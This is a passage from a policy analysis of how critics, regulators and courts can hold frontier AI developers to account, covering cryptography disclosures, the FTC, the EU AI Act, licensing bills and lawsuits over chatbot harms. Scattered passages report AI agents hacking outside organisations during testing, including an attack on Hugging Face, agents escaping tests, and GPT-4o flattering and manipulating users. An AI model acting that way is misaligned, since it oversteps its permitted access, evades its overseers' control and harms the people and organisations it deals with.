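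In November, Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers a further result, about the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards, and published it on the 30th. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers that advises on how to disclose such discoveries, found no practical threat to the standards. But the panel's website had appeared before the result did, and *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) recounts how people took the panel's existence as a sign of catastrophe.

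Anthropic and OpenAI had also made discoveries they would not publish. On 2 December the NSA (the American codebreaking agency) and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA that same day urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer methods.

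The companies explained themselves three days later in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models and told the government. The companies did not name any algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that adversaries could make similar discoveries anyway.

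By then others were guessing at the missing details. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that one cryptographer tried to infer the weak method from the NSA's guidance, and that Schneier passed on a claim from an unnamed source. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency prices plunged and that even security experts struggled to tell how severe the threat was.

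| Finding | What the public got | What stayed private | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws found by Mythos Preview | Totals, hashes and details of some fixed flaws | Details of unfixed flaws | Security firms and maintainers |
| November result on new encryption standards | The result itself, after private review | Nothing that reviewers considered a practical threat | Cryptographers, in public |
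| December weaknesses in encryption already in use | Their existence and general nature | Algorithms, methods and dates | Governments, in private |

Withholding the methods was probably right, because the advice to switch is the same whatever the attack, and organisations can follow it without understanding the mathematics. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to judge, because publishing them would show defenders what to replace first as well as showing attackers where to look. Soghoian warns that a rushed switch will cost more than a planned one and could take important systems down.

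### When is secrecy an excuse?

A developer can give the same explanation for hiding a dangerous result as for hiding an embarrassing one, and outsiders can't easily tell which it is hiding. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

A useful test is whether the withheld item would help an attacker. The December methods clearly would, while the dates of discovery are more doubtful. The dates might reveal something about how fast the models work, but publishing them would also let outsiders check the companies' claim that they told the government "promptly".

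Critics can also ask who else has seen the evidence. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after an American briefing, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. This makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the danger. But governments have their own interests, and Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. Nobody without access to classified information can answer that.

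Secrecy also deserves more trust when those keeping the secret say when they will reveal it. Anthropic promised to reveal the Mythos flaws after they were fixed, whereas the December statement gives no date or condition for publishing the methods.

Some redactions protect against hazards other than the one the public has in mind. Anthropic, for example, said it redacted METR's study of Anthropic's research because the details could speed up other developers. Faster rivals may be a safety problem, but they are also a commercial problem for Anthropic.

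Critics can also misuse the argument that results are too dangerous to share. An outside group that makes this argument about alarming results should have to meet the same standard as a company.

### Contracts and classification

Some critics have no choice about what to publish. OpenAI's contracts have required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing. A government can classify a finding, and American law makes it a crime to disclose classified information about codes and ciphers. Soghoian understands that the experts who know about the December weaknesses are sworn to secrecy. If so, they aren't allowed to correct even a harmful rumour, and they risk losing access to further information if they do.

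Private citizens have much more freedom. American courts rarely let the government block a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren treated the *Progressive* case differently, partly because the Atomic Energy Act specifically authorised an order blocking publication. No comparable American law makes facts about AI models or biology automatically secret. A critic who discovers a danger with an ordinary customer's account is therefore usually freer to publish it than one who learned of it through special access, though the critic with special access will often have better evidence.

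### Ways to prove a danger without spreading it

Trusted reviewers can examine the full evidence and publish a verdict. This worked well in November, because the review panel's members came from many institutions and had reputations to protect. But the public still has to trust the reviewers. People who suspect the experts of being too close to the industry won't find a verdict convincing, especially if the company chose the reviewers.

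A critic can also publish a summary with a stated level of confidence. For example, an evaluator might report 80 percent confidence that a model gives an untrained person substantial help with one stage of making a weapon, and say how many biologists checked the work. Officials would learn much more from this than from "serious concerns." But a summary is less convincing than a demonstration, and a developer can respond with its own summary and a lower number, leaving most readers with no way to choose between them.

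A critic can delay release and still keep the evidence intact by publishing a hash of the report now and the full report once the danger has passed. But OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75 days, so a report held back for 90 days could appear after the developer had replaced the model. The developer could then dismiss the finding as out of date.

Harmless stand-in tasks let critics show their evidence immediately. In 2024 Li and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, 3,668 multiple-choice questions, after removing the most sensitive material. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, and anyone can run the test. An evaluator could also film a novice growing a harmless microbe with a model's help, using some of the techniques that a dangerous one would require. The developer can object that the real task is harder, or that its model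 would refuse to help with it. Even so, a stand-in task is probably the most persuasive option for the public, because people can see the result.

The company could also show that it can break an encryption method by decrypting a fresh message that an outsider encrypted, without explaining how. This would be hard to fake, but attackers would learn which method was weak, and it only works if the attack is practical to carry out.

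Critics lose less by any of these methods if they only need to persuade a body that can read the full evidence in private. Warren read secret government statements before he ruled on Morland's article. A critic without access to such a body must persuade the public with whatever is safe to print.

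## Where can critics be heard when no agency licenses models?

A licensing board can study confidential evidence and then refuse a license. No American body has that power over frontier AI models, so critics have to take their concerns to bodies with narrower powers or different jobs.

Licence hearings like the one on the Pilgrim reactor gave critics four advantages:

- **A decision date.** The agency had to decide before the plant could run, so critics knew when their evidence would matter.
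- **A duty to prove safety.** The company had to make the case for its plant.
- **A right to question witnesses.** Critics who joined the case could cross-examine the company's experts.
- **A default of no permission.** If the agency did nothing, the company could not run the plant.

Critics of AI can now turn to at least five other venues, and none offers all four advantages for decisions about a model.

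| Venue | Decision date? | Must the company prove safety? | Can critics question its witnesses? | Is the default no permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | No | No | No | No |
| European Commission | No | Partly; it must assess and reduce large-scale risks | No | No |
| State legislature | Yes, for bills | No | No; legislators can | No |
| Air-pollution permit | Often | Yes, for pollution | Sometimes, on appeal | Yes, for the equipment |
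| Shareholder vote | Yes, the annual meeting | No | No, beyond brief questions | No |

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Anyone can send it a complaint, but only the FTC can open an investigation, and it does not have to act.

The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026 and confirmed this at the end of September, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026). The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify.

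The FTC can demand internal documents that no watchdog could obtain by asking. But critics cannot attend the questioning, and federal law exempts the documents from freedom-of-information requests. The public may see them only if the FTC brings a case.

To bring a case, the FTC would have to prove that a company misled consumers or was likely to cause them substantial injury. A break-in at another company's servers doesn't fit this standard well, because the victims may never have used the developer's products. A deception case would be easier if the developer had told customers that its testing was secure.

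If the FTC wins or settles a case, it can impose strong conditions. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. FTC orders often last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments. However, the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act.

Critics have achieved little by going to the FTC so far. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, asked the FTC to stop OpenAI from releasing new commercial versions of its GPT models. The FTC opened an inquiry into OpenAI that year, but the releases continued. The 2026 inquiry has much better evidence, mostly from the companies' own disclosures.

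### The European Commission

The European Commission has had stronger powers under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer, test its models, order it to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's sales were $17 billion every quarter, as they were in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or about 11 days of sales.

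The Commission decides whether to open a case, but the Act gives two groups of outsiders a formal way to prompt one. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission an alert about a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can file a complaint about its developer. A campaign group has neither right, so its best option may be to persuade the scientists to send an alert.

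The Act also makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce large-scale risks, which puts some of the burden of proof on them. They must notify the Commission about such a model but can release it without its approval.

The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents hacked other organisations. Formal investigations could open as early as December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has not yet announced a fine or restricted a model.

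Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin 2026, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. But both companies signed the Code of Practice, which calls for managing risks throughout a model's development. If the exemption applies, the Commission will have the least power before a product's release, when some of the worst incidents have happened.

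### State legislatures

Outsiders have achieved the most in state legislatures. Only a legislator can introduce a bill, but campaigners can draft one and find a legislator to carry it. Encode, an advocacy group founded by students, co-sponsored both of California's main frontier AI bills.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after many AI companies and investors opposed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires disclosure but doesn't let the state block a model. The campaigners got a law by giving up the part that most resembled a licence. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws.

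A legislature has deadlines, because a bill dies if it doesn't pass by the end of the session. But legislators write general rules and do not decide whether a particular model is safe. Congress can also override state law, as a Senate draft in September 2026 would have done (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Permits for data centres

Frontier developers need permission to build data centres, connect them to the grid and burn fuel to power them. Once a company applies, neighbours and campaign groups can usually comment, and sometimes appeal. The agency reviewing the application can refuse it or attach conditions, but only on grounds such as pollution, noise or the supply of electricity.

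The best-known dispute concerns Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX) opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. It stands near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had a lot of industrial pollution. The grid could not supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues local air permits, treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without a permit.

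In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal nonprofit, then hired an aircraft to photograph xAI's site and counted 35 turbines. Thermal images suggested that nearly all were running. The group estimated that the turbines could emit more than 1,200 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, which would make the site one of the largest sources in the area. Residents filled a public hearing in April, and many described asthma and other illnesses in their families.

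In June the civil rights group NAACP gave notice that it would sue under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens take polluters to court. California's SB 53 has no such provision. On 2 July the health department granted the permit for 15 turbines, limiting their emissions and requiring pollution controls. Local groups appealed.

The critics had exposed the extra turbines and forced a public argument about them, but the permit covered as many as xAI had asked for. xAI had also trained its Grok 3 model at Colossus and released it in February, almost five months before the permit. Requiring a permit before equipment can run does little if the agency decides that the equipment doesn't need one.

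In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule clarifying that large turbines generally need permits even if they are portable. By then xAI was running more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Regulators there approved 41 permanent ones in March over residents' objections.

Permits therefore give critics strong influence over pollution but little over AI safety. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI can still oppose a turbine permit, and a refusal might slow the next training run. But the agency can't consider that fear, and the company can move to a friendlier county or state. A campaign that uses asthma as a pretext could also lose the trust of the neighbours it depends on.

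### Shareholder votes

Under a long-standing federal rule, anyone who has held at least $2,000 of a public company's shares for three years can ask the other shareholders to vote on a proposal, though the Securities and Exchange Commission has been considering changes that would make proposals easier for companies to exclude. The votes are usually advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority.

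In 2024, more than a third of shareholder votes at Apple supported a request from the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, for a report on the company's use of AI. A proposal at Meta for a report on AI and misinformation got only about 17 percent. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 percent of the votes at Meta, so no proposal can pass if he opposes it. Alphabet's founders also hold a majority of its votes.

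Outsiders can't use shareholder proposals at OpenAI, which has postponed its stock-market listing (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At listed companies, a proposal can make the board answer in writing and show how many investors are worried. This publicity is useful, but a proposal can't stop a model's release.

### The White House Accord

The US government has asked developers to accept checks voluntarily. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump prefers to AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

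1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and should keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

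The accord had no deadlines or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start".

The deadlines were announced on 3 December, after the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials Trump had appointed to deal with AI. By 31 December, each company should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

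Each company hires its auditors, who report their findings to a committee of its board. The accord gives critics no right to submit evidence, and the Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). A June executive order lets developers offer the government an early look at some models, but officials cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

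Public promises with dates are still easier to check than general statements of concern. In January a watchdog can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is and what the auditor may see. OpenAI can name the four assessors it signed in November. If a company falsely tells customers it has an independent auditor, the FTC might be able to treat the claim as deceptive. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the Force's leaders.

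### Three federal bills

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
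| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main power | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before any advanced model is released | Binding standards; blocking models; limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Republican sponsor | No | No | Yes, Maloy |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised bill | Introduced | Discussion draft |

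Only MONITOR would create a full licence, because a developer could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. If the regulator did nothing, the model would stay unreleased.

SAFE AI comes close to licensing. Government staff would test models before a company used them internally and again before release, and the models would have to meet official standards. Testing before internal use could catch dangers that a licence for public release would miss, such as the attack on Hugging Face. But most of the measures would start only after 18 months, and at the recent pace OpenAI would replace its top model about seven times before then. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt work would start much sooner.

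FRONTIER is the furthest from a licence. An earlier version, from July, was co-sponsored by a Republican, Rep. Jay Obernolte, and would have required annual audits from developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had $50 million in revenue, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on an online forum. That version would also have overridden some state laws, but none of the three current proposals would override stronger ones.

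None of the three is law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then dies. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, but Trump could still veto them.

### The case against licensing

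Opponents of licensing worry that large companies would use it to keep out small ones. A company with hundreds of lawyers can handle an application that would overwhelm a start-up. Large companies are also helping to write the rules. Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI published a full plan for federal regulation in June, just as Washington was looking for one.

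A high threshold would answer part of this objection. A start-up that spends $20 million on training would not need a licence under a rule that begins at $1 billion. The rule would still burden a new company that wanted to compete at the frontier, but such a company can already afford a training run costing well over $100 million. The companies have not united behind licensing. Of the five company plans described earlier, only Microsoft's, from 2023, proposed a licence by name, although the agency in Anthropic's plan could also block a model.

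A regulator can also be captured by growing too close to the industry it oversees, as the Atomic Energy Commission did while promoting nuclear power. But its hearings gave critics a way to expose the problem. Capture is therefore a good argument for public hearings and for a regulator with no duty to promote AI, but a weaker one for having no regulator, which would leave the decisions to the companies.

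Delay is a more serious problem. Boston Edison waited about 32 months for Pilgrim's operating licence. If OpenAI had to wait that long, it could develop about 13 new top models before the regulator decided on the first. Delay can also make people less safe, for example if defenders have to wait for a model that finds software flaws.

Congress could set a short deadline for review, such as the 20 working days that the EU's Code treats as enough for most tests. But if models were approved automatically at the deadline, one could be released without the regulator having decided to allow it. Another option is to license the developer's testing and security practices, with a fresh review only when a model is much more capable than the last. This would be faster, but the regulator could miss a weakness in a particular model.

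One argument against licensing is that American companies would lose their lead if they had to wait for approval while Chinese companies went ahead. A licensing requirement could keep foreign companies from selling unapproved models in the United States, but it could do little to stop people from downloading open weights from abroad.

How much a licence would slow American developers depends on what needs approval. If it covers only public release, developers can keep training and using new models internally while they wait, so their research need not slow much. But such a licence would not protect the public from accidents inside the company. A licence for training or internal use would protect the public more, but it would also shrink America's lead over China more, unless China accepted similar limits.

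Even a strict licence would not guarantee critics a hearing, as the Avandia case showed. The reactor critics got one because the law gave people affected by a plant the right to request a hearing. Congress would have to write a similar right into any AI law and decide who counts as affected by a model that people can use anywhere.

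## Can damages suits change how developers behave?

Someone hurt by a product can sue the maker for damages without waiting for Congress to create a forum for the complaint, and a court has to consider any claim that fits existing law. Damages make careless conduct more expensive. Discovery, the stage at which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony, can also show what the company knew.

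### How tobacco plaintiffs began to win

Smokers brought more than 800 claims against cigarette makers between 1954 and 1994. Juries found for the smoker in only two, and appeals courts reversed both verdicts. The companies disputed the cause of each plaintiff's illness, argued that smokers had chosen the risk, and made every case ruinously expensive to bring. In 1988 a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer, but held her 80 percent responsible. An appeals court threw out the award, and the family dropped the case in 1992.

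This changed because new documents and new plaintiffs appeared in 1994. Better science was not the reason, since the evidence on lung cancer had been strong since the 1950s. In one leaked memo from 1963, Brown & Williamson's top lawyer wrote that the company was in "the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Weeks before the leak became news, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

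That May, Mississippi sued the tobacco industry for the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies could not argue that the state had chosen to smoke. The state could also add up its costs across thousands of patients, so the cause of any one patient's cancer mattered less. More than 40 states followed, and Minnesota's lawyers obtained about 35 million pages through discovery.

In November 1998, the tobacco companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising, and close three industry bodies. The states' claims probably did the most to change the industry's conduct, because only they produced marketing limits across most of the country. Those claims would have been much weaker without the industry's internal documents.

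Sources disagree about how much tobacco companies changed their conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Suits Could Reshape Industry, Not Just Profits* (2026) says the direct effect was mainly financial, with companies raising prices to cover the payments, and that a cigarette today is nearly identical to one from 1995. Bloomberg Law's *Why Social Media Litigation Will Change the Game* (2026) argues that the most important effect was cultural. The higher prices did lead people to smoke less, and companies could raise them easily because nearly all the big ones had to pay at once. An AI developer that loses a lawsuit alone can't raise prices so easily, because its customers can switch to a rival.

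### What a plaintiff has to prove

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to prove that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. In a product-liability claim, the plaintiff has to prove a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings. Many states then apply strict liability, so the maker can be liable even if it was careful.

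| Element | Cigarettes | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Owed to the people who smoked them | Easier to show for users than for strangers whom a user harms |
| Breach or defect | Documents showed hidden dangers | No settled standard of safe design; models change every few months |
| Causation | Strong population studies; weaker proof for one smoker | Detailed records of one user's chats; few population studies |
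| Damage | Cancer and other disease | Clear for a death; doubtful for distress, financial loss or a near miss |

The duty to strangers is already in dispute. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Families from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, may have a better case on this point. Seven suits allege that, before the February 2026 shooting there, OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026).

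To prove a design defect, plaintiffs often need to show that a safer design was available. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, argue that OpenAI already had one. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, their complaint alleges that the company used its technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not to stop conversations about self-harm.

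To help prove causation, chatbot plaintiffs have logs of every word the chatbot produced, whereas smokers had no record of how each cigarette affected their lungs. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son died, said that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of the boy's sessions with ChatGPT. But the logs can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. In the Raine case, OpenAI replied that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

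Population studies could help settle this, but few exist. Jane Bambauer, a media law professor, said researchers have "almost nothing" on AI compared with social media, and that the models keep changing (Mak (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment*). Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who is suing xAI, told Mak the link to harm is easier to show for chatbots, because a teenager may be talking to one moments before dying. That helps in an individual case, but a study of many users would be much better evidence that a design is dangerous in general.

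The legal definition of damage also excludes some real harms. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* cites a case in which a federal judge dismissed gambling-addiction claims against DraftKings because New York law required a physical injury. A user who became delusional but was never physically hurt could face the same obstacle.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability usually covers things rather than ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, because the ideas in a book are not a product. AI companies would like courts to treat a chatbot's answers the same way.

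Megan Garcia's case was the first important test. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after long conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional characters. The company argued that its chatbot was a service producing protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, as *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* recounts. She was not ready at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were speech.

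Conway also refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The case then settled, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

Plaintiffs can win damages even if a court rules that the technology they are suing over is not a product. In 2023 a California judge, Carolyn Kuhl, held that social media platforms are not products but let negligence claims against them continue. Her *Minute Order* (Kuhl, 2026) then rejected Meta's attempt to end one of those cases before trial. In March 2026, jurors awarded the plaintiff $6 million, according to Psychiatric Times (2026).

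Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, is probably a weaker defence for AI companies than for social networks, because the company's own model writes the answers. Courts have rejected it for chatbots, according to The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Free speech is a more serious obstacle to these suits. A court may treat a missing age check or a feature that encourages dependence as product design rather than speech, but find it harder to punish a company for a particular sentence its chatbot wrote. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* warns that the law will stay unsettled until appeals courts rule.

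### What the main cases have changed

| | Character.AI suits | ChatGPT suits | *Bartz v. Anthropic* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm alleged | Deaths and self-harm of minors | Deaths, self-harm and delusions | Copying of pirated books |
| Status, early December 2026 | Main family suits settled in January; company bankrupt | 33 coordinated cases; apparently no verdict | $1.5 billion settlement approved; appeals filed |
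| Change in conduct | Under-18s lost open-ended chat | Parental controls; a version for teenagers | Pirated files to be destroyed |
| Internal documents made public | Few | Few so far | Records of how Anthropic got its books |

Character.AI made the largest change to its product when it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. In January 2026, it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on private terms. The suits surely contributed to the ban, but federal officials and legislators were also pressing the company by then.

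Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes serious revenue problems as well as lawsuits, so the families' suits weren't the only cause. Bankruptcy generally pauses private suits and leaves the remaining plaintiffs to compete with other creditors. State attorneys general have told the court that any sale must address child safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

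OpenAI faces many more cases. Seven suits filed in November 2025 alleged that it had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that the model was manipulative and dangerously inclined to flatter users, Fortune reported. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases under one judge (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Florida and other states have also sued the company.

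OpenAI published a post about its safety plans on the day the Raines sued, and introduced parental controls a month later. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI made these changes without losing a trial. The timing suggests that lawsuits helped prompt them, though the company was also responding to publicity and to regulators.

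### Why the book case paid so much

*Bartz v. Anthropic* led to a much larger payout than any chatbot case. Three authors sued in 2024 because Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, a legal form of copying, but that this did not excuse building a library of pirated copies (Jones Walker summarises the decision). The two sides agreed to settle that August.

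The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts Anthropic's settlement at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, before fees and costs. Copyright law sets a range of damages per work, so the authors did not have to prove lost sales. Anthropic would have owed about $360 million at the common award of $750 a work, and about $72 billion at the maximum of $150,000 for deliberate infringement. A company facing that range has a strong reason to settle. People harmed by an unsafe model have no similar set range of damages.

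The plaintiffs also didn't need a wealthy watchdog to pay for the case, because their lawyers worked for a share of any money recovered. The lawyers asked for $187.5 million in fees. The judge cut this to about $101.5 million, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), which is still more than AISI's annual budget. Two of the three appeals filed since then come from other law firms and concern the fees.

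The settlement has had less effect on how Anthropic builds models. Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files but can keep its models, and authors can still sue over its models' outputs or its later conduct. The payment equals about eight days of its third-quarter 2026 revenue, though it was a much heavier burden when the company agreed to it. Anthropic had also begun switching to printed books that it bought and scanned months before the authors sued, and evidence in Alsup's ruling shows that legal worries were part of the reason. This is decent evidence that liability can change conduct before anyone sues, at least when the law is fairly clear and the potential damages are large.

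### How much discovery reveals

A suit can force a developer to produce documents that no outside evaluator or journalist could demand. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms representing the authors who sued in *Bartz*, says in *Copyright Claimholders' Class Action Against Anthropic* that discovery covered Anthropic's models and its sources of books. Axios expects AI companies' "historic paper trail" to be used in countless court fights.

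The public may see little of the evidence a lawsuit uncovers. Companies usually hand over sensitive documents under a protective order, which bars the other side from sharing them. Some filings in *Bartz* stayed sealed until 21 January 2026, five months after the deal. An early settlement can also end a case before the evidence is presented at a public trial, as happened with Character.AI.

Minnesota avoided this by making a public document archive part of its tobacco settlement. Lawyers in the AI cases could ask for the same, but grieving families may reasonably prefer privacy and a quick payment. A state or campaign group has more reason to hold out for publication.

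The subject of the suit also limits what lawyers can request. In a case about GPT-4o and self-harm, they should be able to get OpenAI's tests of how that model behaves towards vulnerable users, but probably not plans for containing agents that can hack. Some evidence would be relevant to both dangers, such as proof that managers shortened safety testing to meet a launch date.

### Could damages deter a catastrophe?

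In theory, a company that must pay for the harm it causes will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. This fails when the harm exceeds everything the company owns.

Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. A precaution costing $3 billion a year would halve that chance. It would save society an average of $5 billion a year (0.5 percent of $1 trillion), so it is worth buying. But the company can't lose more than $100 billion, so the precaution would save it an average of only $0.5 billion a year, and a company that cared only about money would skip it.

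In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed holding developers strictly liable for the distinctive dangers of advanced AI. Courts would also add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an accident suggests that something much worse could have happened. This would make the company pay for the risk of a disaster while the company still existed and had money.

In the example, the company could never pay $900 billion of the disaster's cost. With a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, that unpaid share averages $9 billion a year. Suppose the company also has a 10 percent chance each year of a smaller accident with the same cause. If a court added $90 billion in punitive damages to each such accident, the company would expect to pay that $9 billion a year. If the precaution halved both risks, it would save the company $4.5 billion in expected punitive damages in addition to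 the $0.5 billion, which is more than its $3 billion cost.

The proposal works only if small accidents are frequent. If the chance of one were only 2 percent a year, the punitive award would have to be $450 billion, which the company couldn't pay either. A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and even forecasters disagree widely about that.

Existing law also restricts punitive damages. Many states reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident caused $100 million in damage, that guideline would suggest a limit of about $900 million, a hundredth of the amount needed in the example. In 2007, in a case against the tobacco company Philip Morris, the Court added that jurors may not punish a company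 for harm to people outside the lawsuit. A new statute might help, but the courts could strike it down.

### From chatbots to catastrophic risk

If the families suing OpenAI win, developers will probably take more care with vulnerable users, through measures like age checks, crisis referrals and better monitoring of long conversations. These measures do little to stop an agent from escaping a test or to protect a model's weights from theft.

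The Tumbler Ridge cases could matter more. If courts decide that a developer must act on clear signs that a user plans to kill strangers, lawyers could argue that the same duty covers a user who asks for help with a biological weapon. Developers would then have a financial reason to look for such users and report them, although too broad a duty could encourage them to report innocent people.

Product liability law is a poor fit for accidents during internal testing, because the company has not sold the victim anything. A business hacked by an escaped agent would more likely have to prove that the developer was negligent. The July attack on Hugging Face might meet that test, since OpenAI had missed several warnings. But the attackers obtained only a limited amount of private data, so ordinary compensation would probably be small for a company of OpenAI's size.

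## Can a court stop development before the harm occurs?

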